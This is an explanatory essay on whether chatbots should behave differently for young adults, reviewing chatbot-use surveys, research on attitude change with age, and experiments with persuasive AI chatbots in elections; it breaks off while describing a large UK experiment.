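# Should conversational AI behave differently for young adults?

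## Young adults, chatbots and what behaving differently would mean

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that converse in ordinary language, such as the widely used ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Gemini, from Google. Rules that vary a chatbot's behaviour by age mostly protect children, and almost all of them stop applying at 18. People just over 18 are legally adults and use chatbots a great deal, often while making their first large decisions about work, money and love. Whether a chatbot should treat a 20-year-old differently from a 45-year-old depends partly on facts about age and influence that researchers can measure, and partly on a few distinctions that are easy to blur.

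A young adult is a person aged about 18 to 25, but publishers market "young adult" fiction to teenagers. A chatbot that plays characters from a young adult novel may therefore have 14-year-old users, which makes it a matter for child protection.

### Emerging adulthood

The idea that these years are a distinct stage of life comes mainly from the American psychologist Jeffrey Arnett. In *Emerging Adulthood* (2000), he proposed that people in industrialised countries now spend their late teens and twenties, especially the years from 18 to 25, as neither adolescents nor settled adults. He rejected the name "young adulthood" for this period because, he argued, most people aged 18 to 25 do not think they have fully reached adulthood, and the label fits people in their thirties better.

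His evidence included US demographic figures from the 1990s. Over 95% of 12- to 17-year-olds lived with a parent and over 98% were unmarried. By 30, about three-quarters had married and about the same share had children. Between those ages, people's household and schooling were hard to predict from their age. When researchers asked Americans in their late teens and early twenties whether they had reached adulthood, most said they had in some respects but not in others. Several kinds of risky behaviour, including binge drinking and drunk driving, peaked at 18 to 25 rather than in adolescence.

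Arnett attributed that peak partly to young adults' wish for new experiences and partly to their circumstances, since parents no longer supervise them and a spouse and children do not yet constrain them. Substance use fell steeply after marriage and again after parenthood. If he was right, age is partly a proxy for how a person lives, and a rule based on age would cover a married 23-year-old with a baby but miss a single 29-year-old.

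Arnett himself wrote that emerging adulthood exists only in cultures that postpone adult roles. He cited a review of 186 traditional non-Western cultures, of which only 20% had any period between adolescence and adulthood, and he noted that young American Mormons, who tend to marry early, have a short one. He also suspected that working-class young people get less chance to explore. The sociologist Côté was harsher, titling a 2014 critique "The dangerous myth of emerging adulthood". Sociological critics hold that worsening economic conditions pushed young people into a long, precarious transition to adulthood, and that Arnett mistook their ways of coping for free choice.

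Arnett (2016), in *Does emerging adulthood theory apply across social classes?*, replied with a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. People from different classes described the period in similar terms and held similar views of work, love and marriage. They differed in how often they felt depressed and in whether they had financial support for education. The similarities are a fair defence of the theory, but depression and lack of money matter a good deal when judging how much harm bad advice can do. For example, a student whose parents pay the rent can recover from a mistake that would ruin someone without that support.

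The upper age limit is also not fixed. *Not "Just a Teenage Girl in Her Twenties"*, from the American Psychiatric Association, describes a newer proposal by Karen Gilmore and Pamela Meersand to split the period into ages 18 to 23 and 24 to 30. No legal or social changes at 25 compare with those at 18. Survey organisations mostly report on ages 18 to 29, so figures for "young adults" usually include people in their late twenties.

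### Who uses chatbots

The most detailed recent American figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. A separate Pew table, *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, tracks ChatGPT use since 2023.

| Age | Ever use a chatbot, 2024 | Ever use a chatbot, 2026 | Use one daily, 2026 | Ever use ChatGPT, 2025 | Ever use ChatGPT, 2026 |
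|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 25% | 37% |
| 65+ | 12% | 23% | 7% | 10% | 19% |

People in their thirties and forties are catching up with under-30s in chatbot use. In 2025, Pew found that ChatGPT use was 17 percentage points higher among under-30s. In 2026 the gap was 6 points, and the two groups were equally likely to use a chatbot daily. Pew changed the wording of its questions in 2026, which may explain some of the rise in reported use, though the wording changed for every age group.

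Other surveys also find that young adults use AI more, though the size of the gap varies. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 73% of people aged 18 to 29 used AI for personal purposes in November 2025, compared with about 65% of both those aged 30 to 44 and those aged 45 to 59, and 50% of those over 60. In a July 2025 poll by NORC and the Associated Press, reported by Newsday, 74% of under-30s used AI to find information at least some of the time, compared with 60% of all adults. The age gap was much wider for coming up with ideas, which about 6 in 10 people under 30 had used AI to do, compared with 2 in 10 of those over 60.

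The age gap looks wider in Europe. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that in 2025, 64% of EU residents aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 33% of everyone up to 74 and 7% of those over 65. The youngest group includes minors, and study explains much of its use, since 62% of its users named formal education as a purpose.

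Company and web-traffic data both show older users catching up. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (OECD.AI, 2026) estimated that people aged 35 and over made up 38% of visitors to the main chatbot sites in February 2024 and 48% two years later. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that users under 35 still sent the largest share of messages, but older users were gaining. India is an exception. People aged 18 to 24 alone send just under half of all messages there, according to OpenAI figures reported by IANS in *India leads global ChatGPT use for coding, data analysis*. However, young people's share of messages depends on how many of them a country has, so it does not show how much the typical 20-year-old uses ChatGPT.

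OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that users over 35 account for a "5% higher share" of messages than a year before, which could mean a rise of 5 percent or 5 percentage points. If their share had been 40%, a rise of 5 percent would take it to 42%, because 5% of 40 is 2, while a rise of 5 percentage points would take it to 45%. Most of the findings on persuasion and advice are given in percentage points, which are calculated by subtracting one percentage from another.

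Heavy use does not show that young adults are credulous. In the NORC survey, 55% of those aged 18 to 29 had at least some trust in information from AI, the same share as among those aged 45 to 59. Pew found that adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group about AI's effect on society, with 48% expecting it to be negative. Neither result shows how easily a chatbot could sway them, since people can distrust a source in general and still follow its advice in a particular case.

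### Two ways to have a young adult as a user

A company can build a chatbot for young adults, such as a study assistant that a university buys for its undergraduates or a dating coach advertised all over campus. The developer of an audience-targeted product like these knows in advance roughly who will use it, so it can test the product on people of that age and apply one set of behaviours to everybody. The occasional 50-year-old undergraduate gets the same treatment and probably loses little by it.

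A general assistant such as ChatGPT serves both a 19-year-old and her grandfather, and it can treat them differently only once one of them states an age, mentions a hall of residence, or reveals enough for software to estimate their age. All of these methods produce errors, so a 35-year-old might get the version meant for a 20-year-old and never find out. They also require processing more personal information about everyone, including users who turn out to be older. Evidence that is good enough to shape a study assistant could therefore be too weak to justify sorting a general assistant's users by age.

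A chatbot could behave differently for young adults in its tone, the content it permits and its use of persuasion. Suppose a 20-year-old is thinking of leaving university to join a friend's start-up. The mildest change would be in tone. The chatbot might explain what share options are, whereas it would assume an older user had some experience. Restricting content would be cruder, for instance by refusing to discuss borrowing money to invest in the company. On persuasion, the chatbot could set out the considerations on each side, argue for staying at university, or argue for whatever earns its operator money.

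Some influence involves no argument. Many chatbots have a persona, a character with a name and a manner, and a persona that chats about friends who dropped out and did well presents dropping out as normal without recommending it. Relationship-building covers remembering the user's troubles, expressing affection and prompting the user to come back tomorrow. Use of data, the least visible of the six, concerns whether the conversation about dropping out is added to an advertising profile, is used to train future models, or is not used at all.

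These changes need different amounts of justification. Explaining share options to someone who already understands them wastes ten seconds. Refusing to discuss a lawful investment with a legal adult denies her something she is entitled to, and her age bracket alone doesn't justify that. The justification needed also depends on whether she can switch the behaviour off. A distinct standard, meaning a rule that applies to young adults and not to older ones, can either restrict what a chatbot does or require it to give more help.

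### Four questions

For any kind of influence, the case for a distinct standard depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Is the effect larger at 18 to 25 than later?
2. Is exposure greater?
3. Do the consequences last longer?
4. Would a universal standard, one rule for adult users of every age, do as well?

The question about effects concerns susceptibility, which is how much a person changes when a given influence reaches them. Exposure is how often that influence reaches them. People often confuse the two because greater susceptibility and greater exposure both lead to more young people being harmed.

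An example with an invented effect shows the difference. Suppose that daily chatbot use raises the share of people who make a particular bad financial decision from 10% to 20% at every age. The effect is 10 percentage points for everyone, so the example assumes that all ages are equally susceptible. We can then apply this effect to Pew's real figures for daily use, in groups of 1,000 people.

| Age | Daily users per 1,000 | Effect on each daily user | Extra bad decisions per 1,000 |
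|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 310 | 10 points | 31 |
| 30–49 | 340 | 10 points | 34 |
| 50–64 | 190 | 10 points | 19 |
| 65+ | 70 | 10 points | 7 |

People under 30 suffer more than four times as much harm as people over 65, even though a chatbot sways a 20-year-old no more easily than a 70-year-old. They suffer slightly less than people in their thirties and forties, whom nobody proposes to protect as a group. If the effect were 20 points for people under 30 and still 10 points for everyone else, the youngest group would make 62 extra bad decisions per 1,000. Age would then be a moderator, a characteristic that makes an effect larger or smaller.

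The two versions of the example call for different rules. A safeguard, such as a delay and a warning before any financial advice, might be annoying enough to be worth having only if it prevents more than 15 bad decisions per 100 daily users. In the version where the effect is 20 points for under-30s, the safeguard is worthwhile for them but not for anyone else, so a separate standard makes sense. In the version where the effect is 10 points at all ages, it isn't worthwhile for any age group. If susceptibility and stakes are equal, each user gains the same amount from protection, however many users there are in each group. Young adults' greater exposure is therefore a good reason to study them first but not to give them their own rule. Exposure can also mean hours per user, and harm might rise faster than hours do, but a limit based on hours would address that and cover heavy users of any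 age.

To show that age changes a chatbot's effect, a study has to compare the effects in different age groups directly. Suppose an experiment finds that a chatbot shifts opinion by 8 points among people under 26, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 2 to 14. Among older people the shift is 5 points, with an interval from −1 to 11. Only the first interval excludes zero, but that does not show that the chatbot works on the young and not on the old. The difference between the two effects is 3 points, with an interval from about −5.5 to 11.5, which is compatible with no age difference and even with older people being more susceptible. Detecting whether an effect varies with age often takes a far larger study than detecting the effect itself.

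Arnett's work supports both sides of the argument about how long consequences last. He wrote that most people have made choices with lasting consequences by their late twenties, and that older adults looking back on their lives most often place the important events in these years. A small push at 20 could then matter for decades. But he also described a period of constant revision, in which students change subjects more than once and about 40% of young Americans move back in with their parents and out again. Many decisions made at 20 will not last until 23. These findings don't show how long a chatbot's influence lasts, which needs its own evidence.

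Advocates of special treatment for young adults most often skip the question of whether a universal standard would protect them just as well. A rule against flattering users into bad investments protects a 20-year-old no less when it also protects a 60-year-old, who may have more savings to lose, and a chatbot can apply it without guessing anyone's age. A separate standard is justified only if the protection does more good than harm for young adults but not for older ones, or if young adults need something that would leave older adults worse off.

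## Whether attitudes change more easily between 18 and 25

In psychology, an attitude is a person's evaluation of something, such as a policy, group or institution. Social scientists have argued for decades over whether young adults' attitudes are easier to change than other people's. The best-known position, the impressionable years hypothesis, is that attitudes are unusually open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood and settle afterwards. Its supporters point out that people of this age vote for the first time, start full-time work or join the army, and have to form opinions on many questions they never needed to think about before.

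### The rival hypotheses

Visser and Krosnick (1998), in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, describe the main alternatives. Under the increasing persistence hypothesis, people's attitudes become gradually harder to change throughout life, because people accumulate experience and their friends increasingly share their views. Under the life stages hypothesis, openness to change also falls after early adulthood, but it rises again in old age, as friends die, people leave their jobs and arguing back takes more effort. Under the lifelong openness hypothesis, people stay at least somewhat open to change at every age. This concerns the overall level of openness, so it could be true alongside any of the others.

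| Hypothesis | Openness at 20 | Openness at 45 | Openness at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionable years | High | Low | Low |
| Increasing persistence | High | Lower | Lowest |
| Life stages | High | Low | High |
| Lifelong openness | At least some | At least some | At least some |

All four hypotheses are consistent with 20-year-olds being easier to sway than 45-year-olds. The case for a rule that covers people up to 25 depends more on how steeply openness falls in the mid-twenties and whether it rises again later. If the life stages hypothesis is right, a safeguard for people who are easily swayed should cover 75-year-olds too.

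The classic example of attitude change in youth is the psychologist Theodore Newcomb's 1930s study of women at Bennington College in Vermont. Most came from conservative families, and they became more liberal the longer they stayed at the largely liberal college. When Newcomb and his colleagues traced them decades later, most had kept their liberal views. This suggests that views acquired at 20 can last a lifetime. But Newcomb had no comparison group of 45-year-olds who spent four years in the same place, so he could not tell whether older people would have changed less. Many of the women had also married liberal men and made liberal friends, which probably helped them keep their views.

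### Separating change from measurement error

Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, compared age groups directly, using panel surveys in which the same people answered the same questions several times. One panel followed 1,132 US adults from 1956 to 1960, and another followed 1,320 from 1972 to 1976.

The obvious method is to correlate people's answers at one interview with their answers at the next and see which age group has the weakest correlation. However, people also give different answers because they misread a question, pick a box at random or have no real opinion. Krosnick and Alwin therefore used a model with two equations:

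- answer = true attitude + random error
- true attitude now = stability × true attitude last time + real change

Three interviews are enough to distinguish real change from random error, because only real change accumulates over time. For example, two hypothetical groups could give equally inconsistent answers from one interview to the next.

| | Interviews 1 and 2 | Interviews 2 and 3 | Interviews 1 and 3 | Reliability | Stability |
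|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Group B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real attitudes. In a simple version of the model, the correlation between neighbouring interviews is reliability times stability, and the correlation between interviews 1 and 3 is reliability times stability squared. Groups A and B look alike if we compare only neighbouring interviews, because the correlation is 0.60 in both. In group A, the correlation is no weaker between interviews 1 and 3, so attitudes have not really changed and all the inconsistency is error. In group B, it falls to 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by 0.60 gives a stability of 0.75, so attitudes in this group have changed, though the answers contain less error than group A's.

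After correcting for measurement error, Krosnick and Alwin found that attitudes were least stable at ages 18 to 25 and more stable at all later ages, but that stability did not keep rising steadily. This supports the impressionable years hypothesis over the increasing persistence hypothesis, which predicts a steady rise. People aged 66 to 83 also gave less consistent answers, but because of greater measurement error rather than changes in their attitudes.

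The youngest groups were small, with 94 people in the earlier panel and 208 in the later one. Even an ordinary correlation of 0.60 among 94 people has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.72, and correcting for measurement error makes the estimate less certain. The surveys also left out people living in student dormitories or serving in the military, so they missed many young adults who might use a university's study assistant. Most later panel studies also found that stability was lowest at these ages.

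### Why unstable attitudes need not be susceptible ones

Even a perfect estimate of attitude stability would not show whether young adults' attitudes change more easily, because stability depends on both susceptibility and exposure to opposing views, and young adults get a lot of exposure. Suppose a 20-year-old moves to a new city, shares a house with people who disagree with her about politics, and changes her mind twice in two years. A 45-year-old who stays in the same job with the same friends hears no serious challenge to his views and keeps them. He might have changed just as much if he had lived in her house.

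Tyler and Schuller (1991) tried to separate how often people have experiences that might change their attitudes from how much those experiences affect them. Younger adults reported having some of these experiences more often. But the link between how good or bad an experience had been and the person's later attitude was strongest among older respondents, and Tyler and Schuller concluded that older people were more susceptible to attitude change.

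Visser and Krosnick objected that people's attitudes could shape their experiences, rather than the other way around. Someone who expects the worst of a government office may pick a fight with the clerk, or remember an ordinary visit as a bad one. If older people do this more, their experiences and attitudes will match more closely even when the experiences haven't changed their attitudes. This is a good objection, but it only removes Tyler and Schuller's evidence that older people are susceptible to attitude change, without providing evidence that young people are.

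### Giving every age the same challenge

Visser and Krosnick exposed people of all ages to the same challenge to see whose attitudes changed. They analysed three telephone surveys, whose samples were far more representative than a laboratory could have attracted.

In 1996, interviewers asked 1,511 US adults to imagine one country invading another and to say whether the United States should use force against the invader. Of these adults, 46% said they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite. In a 1986 survey, 1,113 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area gave their views on four policies about race and heard a short counterargument after each answer, and 73% said they would change their minds on at least one policy.

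People in both surveys might have changed their answers just to please the interviewer. In the race survey, those who cared more about being accepted by others did change more often, but the age pattern remained after Visser and Krosnick allowed for this. They also analysed a survey of 505 adults in Ohio that contained no counterargument. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample for their opinion of global warming before a series of questions about its possible effects, and asked the other half afterwards. Answering the questions about effects first raised the share who called global warming bad by about 16 percentage points.

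For each survey, Visser and Krosnick fitted a curve relating age to attitude change, controlling for education, sex and race. They rescaled age so that 18 was 0 and the oldest respondent's age was 1. A negative coefficient on age and a positive one on age squared produce a U-shaped curve, in which attitudes change least in middle age.

| Challenge | People | Coefficient on age | Coefficient on age squared | Age at lowest point | Fall from 18 to lowest point |
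|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations disagrees | 1,511 | −0.47 | 0.38 | about 62 | 15 points |
| Counterarguments on race | 1,113 | −0.59 | 0.69 | about 50 | 13 points |
| Thinking about global warming | 505 | −1.50 | 1.64 | about 50 | 34 points |

The last two columns are calculated from the coefficients. Ages in the United Nations survey ran from 18 to 89, so a 40-year-old is 22 years along a 71-year scale, or 0.31. The change from age 18 is then −0.47 × 0.31 + 0.38 × 0.31², or about −0.11. A 40-year-old was therefore about 11 percentage points less likely than an 18-year-old to agree to change their mind, and a 62-year-old about 15 points less likely. These figures assume that the coefficients are changes in probability, which fits the scale of the curve that Visser and Krosnick plotted.

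The evidence for the U shape in the United Nations survey is weak. Visser and Krosnick used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Even then, the squared term reached only the 10% level, equivalent to 20% in the usual two-tailed test. The three surveys combined support the curve much more firmly, with a z score of 3.13, which would easily be significant in a two-tailed test. The combined age effects were small, at 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations. The 34-point fall in the Ohio survey comes from the smallest sample and is probably the least reliable number in the table.

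These results don't show a boundary at 25. The United Nations curve falls by 4 points between 18 and 25, another 7 by 40 and another 4 by 62. This kind of curve would smooth over a sudden drop, but adding a more flexible term did not improve the fit. In the race and global warming surveys, the curves put the oldest respondents 10 and 14 points above the 18-year-olds, respectively. Few respondents were that old, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but Visser and Krosnick were right to read the overall pattern as support for the life stages hypothesis.

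That conflicts with Krosnick's earlier finding that older people's attitudes were stable. Both findings could be true if many older people are persuadable but seldom meet anyone who tries to persuade them. They also seem unaware that they are persuadable. In a 1984 survey of 1,473 people, Visser and Krosnick found that people thought themselves less likely to change their opinions the older they were, with no upturn in old age. A chatbot that asked users whether they were easily swayed would therefore miss many of the oldest users who are.

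The surveys measured reactions within a single call, and in the United Nations and race surveys, people only predicted how they would respond to a hypothetical situation. It is unknown whether anyone still held the new view a month later.

### Power as an explanation

In *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* (2009), Eaton, Visser and colleagues proposed a social reason why middle-aged people resist changing their attitudes. Middle-aged Americans hold a disproportionate share of powerful jobs, and people expect those in power to stick to their decisions. Eaton and colleagues argued that the middle-aged absorb this expectation and apply it to their opinions in general. On this account, a 20-year-old is easier to persuade partly because she is at the bottom of most hierarchies. The explanation does not depend on brain development, which matters more in research on peer pressure.

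Some parts of the argument have better evidence than others. Among 912 working Americans, power over others at work rose until middle age and then fell, and census data on more than 800,000 adults showed the same pattern for management jobs. In a survey of 553 people, the middle-aged were the most likely to say that it is better to have definite opinions than to stay neutral. Eaton and colleagues also gave 49 students a vocabulary task. Among those whose task included words such as "boss" and "dominate", 62.5% then preferred definite opinions, compared with 24% of the others. The experiment adds little to the argument, because the effect is implausibly large for a few words, the sample was very small, and psychologists have failed to replicate many similar results.

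In the most useful test, Eaton and colleagues measured the attitudes of 1,449 adults who supported the death penalty or were neutral about it, before and after they read arguments against it. The fitted curve implies that 18-year-olds moved about 4 points further on a 100-point scale than people around 50, which is a modest difference. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to a chatbot making a written case, although a chatbot can also answer objections, as experiments with AI persuaders allow it to do.

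Men who spent most of their working time supervising others moved about 5 points less than other men, and adjusting for this weakened the effect of age without removing it. Among women, neither age nor power made a detectable difference. The theory may apply only to men, but the difference between the sexes may also be due to chance, since a direct comparison found only marginal evidence for it. Stubborn people may also be more likely to be promoted, in which case stubbornness would lead to power rather than the reverse.

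If Eaton and colleagues are even partly right, a 24-year-old who runs a restaurant kitchen may be harder to persuade than a 50-year-old who has just lost his job. Age would then be a proxy for how someone lives, as with the risky behaviour that Arnett linked to young adults' circumstances.

### Which changes last

People who are easily swayed can return to their old views within days. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked for lasting changes in answers to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times over four years at various points between 2006 and 2014.

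Kiley and Vaisey compare two accounts of how people change. Under active updating, a person who changes her mind keeps the new view until something else changes it, so her second interview should predict her third better than her first does. Under settled dispositions, her answers vary around a fixed baseline, so the first and second interviews should predict the third equally well. Krosnick and Alwin's equations assume that changes carry forward, the assumption that Kiley and Vaisey test.

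One of their examples concerns whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes were temporary or mistakes, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview. Instead 147 did, which suggests that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, changed their minds for good.

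This was fairly typical. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and on most questions less than 1% of people changed their answers lastingly. Only 22 of the 108 questions with some lasting change showed a consistent age difference. Younger people updated more on 14 of those and less on the other 8. Kiley and Vaisey could have missed some differences, because random error hides lasting change and their method cannot detect a shift that moves everybody equally. Many attitudes may also have settled before 18, when the survey starts. Still, if young adults were broadly impressionable, they would probably have updated more than older people on more than 14 of the 183 questions.

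A major public event can have a larger effect. *Generational Imprinting* (Keskintürk, 2026) examined how non-Hispanic White Americans' attitudes to the police changed after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020 and set off enormous protests. The data came from a survey of about 313,000 of them in 2019 and 2020. On a 100-point scale, people aged 18 to 24 became 12 points more unfavourable to the police, compared with 6 points at 25 to 34, 3 points at 35 to 49 and 2 points among people over 50.

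The shift among young people varied by party, however. Democrats aged 18 to 24 shifted by 19 points, independents by 12 and Republicans by 1. Young Republicans initially turned against the police by about 7 points, but most of that change soon disappeared. The change lasted among young Democrats and independents, and it was still present four years later in a smaller panel that counted people up to 29 as young. Keskintürk's explanation is that young people have fewer existing thoughts about a subject to compete with a new one, while their political identity determines which new thoughts they accept.

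The shift at ages 18 to 24 was double the shift at 25 to 34, which is the best evidence that something important changes around 25. Keskintürk also checked whether young people's answers are simply more erratic. In a separate survey covering 2020 to 2022, their answers were more erratic but did not drift in any particular direction compared with older people's. Differences in nearby protests and news sources did not explain the result either. He suggests that differences in attention to race and policing might explain it. If so, young people may have taken in more about these issues, as well as reacting more strongly to what they took in.

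Events in people's own lives seem to matter much less. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) used four long-running panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to estimate how six events, including marriage, parenthood and unemployment, affected 40 political attitudes. The median effect was about 1 point on a 100-point scale, and the general finding was the same whatever age people were when they went through an event. The main exception was starting work, which moved some views on immigration by 8 to 10 points.

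*Unemployment and Redistributive Attitudes during and after the Impressionable Years* reports that, in Dutch data from 2008 to 2025, losing a job increased support for redistribution among young adults but not among older ones. This differs from the previous result but is compatible with it, since redistribution is obviously connected to unemployment and an effect on one attitude at one age could easily disappear in an average over 40 attitudes. Together, the two results suggest that young adults are impressionable about particular things at particular moments, which is a much weaker claim than the hypothesis usually makes.

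### Beliefs outside politics

Most of this research concerns politics, while people ask chatbots about money, health, work and relationships. How far the findings apply to those topics depends on why young adults are more open to persuasion. Visser and Krosnick found that young people attached less importance to political issues than the middle-aged did, felt less certain about them and thought they knew less, and Keskintürk's explanation is similar. If people are easier to persuade when they know little about a topic and have weak commitments on it, then openness should vary by topic as much as by age. A 45-year-old opening her first investment account may be as easy to sway about shares as a student is, and the student may be much harder to sway about video games than the student's father is.

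The answers to Kiley and Vaisey's non-political questions fit this idea fairly well. Lasting change in people's views on whether others can be trusted, and on whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, disappeared after 30. But older people were more likely than younger ones to make lasting changes in their views on whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because few 22-year-olds have had to decide where their parents will live. People may be most impressionable about a practical question when they first have to face it, which for careers, rent and serious relationships is often between 18 and 25.

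Kiley and Vaisey also found that changes in social behaviour, such as going to church or joining a political party, were more likely to last than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and they give her reasons to keep going. By the same logic, a chatbot that persuades a lonely student to join a climbing club, or to leave university, could influence her for longer than one that changes her view of a tax.

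General open-mindedness changes little with age. *Age Differences in Open-Mindedness*, a study of people aged 18 to 87, reports correlations of −0.11 and −0.13 between age and two measures of actively open-minded thinking, which is roughly the willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. Age therefore accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in scores. Open-mindedness also differs from gullibility, because an open-minded person should change her mind only when the evidence is good. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two if they count only how many people in an experiment changed their minds.

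## Whether persuasive chatbots move younger adults more

Experiments with persuasive chatbots address the question more directly than surveys do. A chatbot can ask a 20-year-old why she holds a view and then answer each of her reasons, whereas Visser and Krosnick's interviewers read out fixed counterarguments. Tens of thousands of people have had conversations like this for research. But the researchers mostly wanted to know how much chatbots change people's views on average, so the experiments provide much less evidence about age than their size suggests.

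### How the experiments work

A participant first rates her attitude on a scale, usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns her a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and they exchange messages for several minutes. Afterwards she answers the same question again.

To measure a chatbot's effect, researchers compare people who talked to different chatbots, or to no persuasive chatbot at all. Random assignment makes these groups alike on average in everything else, so any difference between their final answers, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the conversations. Subtracting a person's first answer from their second would not isolate the effect, because answers also vary at random, as they do in panel surveys. But the first answers do make the estimate more precise, because most people's final answers are close to their first.

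To test whether persuasive chatbots move younger adults more, researchers have to compare the effect on participants under 26 with the effect on older ones. Random assignment makes each estimate trustworthy, but researchers can't randomly assign age. If the under-26s move further, it may be because they are young, or because they know less about the subject or trust AI more. This matters for a rule based on age because a chatbot can sometimes observe the real cause directly. For example, it can ask a user how much she knows about mortgages without estimating her age.

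### Three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Most participants named the policy issue that mattered most to them and explained why, though half of the Americans named a personal quality in a candidate instead. A chatbot received what they had written and argued for one of the two main candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

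| Election | Participants | Gap between people given opposing chatbots | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are for the standard version of the chatbot, which talked to 766 people in Canada and 523 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots that argued for opposite sides, so a single chatbot moved people roughly half as much. In Poland, for example, the standard chatbot that supported Karol Nawrocki moved people about 5 points towards him.

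The American effect was much smaller. In the article's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump that a few more facts made little difference. They also ran an experiment on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views, those who talked to chatbots arguing opposite sides ended up 23 points apart. This fits the idea that people are easier to persuade on subjects they know little about.

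Facts seem to have produced most of the effect. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 points in Poland. When the researchers contacted the American participants again, an average of 41 days later, about a third of the original effect remained.

Sources conflict on whether the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They did, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). The article's supplement is the better source because it describes the procedure in detail. According to the supplement, participants in the American experiment heard beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and learned only afterwards that it had instructions to persuade them. The American result therefore can't show that a chatbot persuades people even when they know it is trying to, or whether a warning would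 help younger or older users more.

### Who moved most

Lin and colleagues reported on the effect of age only after a referee asked whether some groups were more susceptible than others. They replied that gender, education and race made no apparent difference, but that there was "some evidence of smaller treatment effects for older participants".

They used a causal forest, a method for finding which characteristics go with larger or smaller effects. It consists of many decision trees, each grown from a random part of the data. To grow a tree, a computer tries many ways of dividing people into two groups, such as under and over 40, or high and low trust in AI, and keeps the division with the largest difference in effect between the groups.

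Suppose participants under 40 who talked to chatbots arguing for opposing sides end up 14 points apart, while those over 40 end up 6 points apart. The gap differs by 8 points between the age groups. If it is 11 points among women and 9 among men, it differs by only 2 points between the sexes, so the computer splits people by age. It then splits each group again, perhaps by education, and continues until the groups are small. This series of splits is called a tree. A few unusual people can change any one tree, so the method averages the results of many trees.

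Researchers can then count how often the trees split people by each characteristic, weighting each split by its depth. In Poland, age ranked first out of 18 characteristics, and the chatbots had smaller effects on older participants. In Canada, trust in AI ranked first out of 19, and the chatbots had larger effects on people who trusted AI more. Lin and colleagues estimated these patterns using participants they had left out of the original search, so the patterns are less likely to be due to chance.

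The Polish result is the most direct evidence so far that age affects how much a chatbot persuades people, but it doesn't show that people under 26 are a distinct group. Lin and colleagues present it as a graph, with no table of effects for particular age groups. The effect is smaller in older people, but it could decline steadily from 18 onwards or start to decline only at 50. A rule for people under 26 would make some sense if the decline is steady, but none if it starts at 50.

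The Canadian result suggests that trust in AI may help identify people who are easily persuaded. In the NORC survey, Americans aged 18 to 29 were no more likely to trust information from AI than those aged 45 to 59. If the same is true of Canadians, and trust is what makes people persuadable, a safeguard only for young adults would miss many of the people who need it. Lin and colleagues also report that people who were more involved in politics were persuaded less, so a politically active 20-year-old may be harder to persuade than an older person with little interest in politics.

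### What a post hoc result is worth

Researchers choose a post hoc analysis after collecting their data. When they preregister an analysis, they publish their plan beforehand, so they cannot try twenty comparisons and report the best one. Lin and colleagues had preregistered their main tests but not the causal forest. A referee objected that an early revision treated the forest's results as confirmed, and the final version labels them exploratory.

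Some characteristic has to come first even if none of them has any effect. If every characteristic were equally likely to come first by chance, age would do so in at least one of the two countries about one time in ten. The true probability may be higher, because a characteristic with many possible values is more likely to come first by chance. The method can divide people at dozens of different ages but can divide men from women in only one way.

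On the other hand, earlier research gave a reason to look at age. Visser and Krosnick had found that young adults changed their answers more than the middle-aged, and Eaton and colleagues had found the same for written arguments about the death penalty, at least among men. A post hoc result deserves less suspicion when it agrees with earlier research. However, the Polish result fits that research only for the younger half of adulthood, since Visser and Krosnick also found that people became easier to sway again in old age. The Polish result is strong enough to justify a preregistered experiment on age, but not a rule.

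### Larger experiments that leave age out

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot and could exchange up to ten. On average, they exchanged seven rounds over about nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

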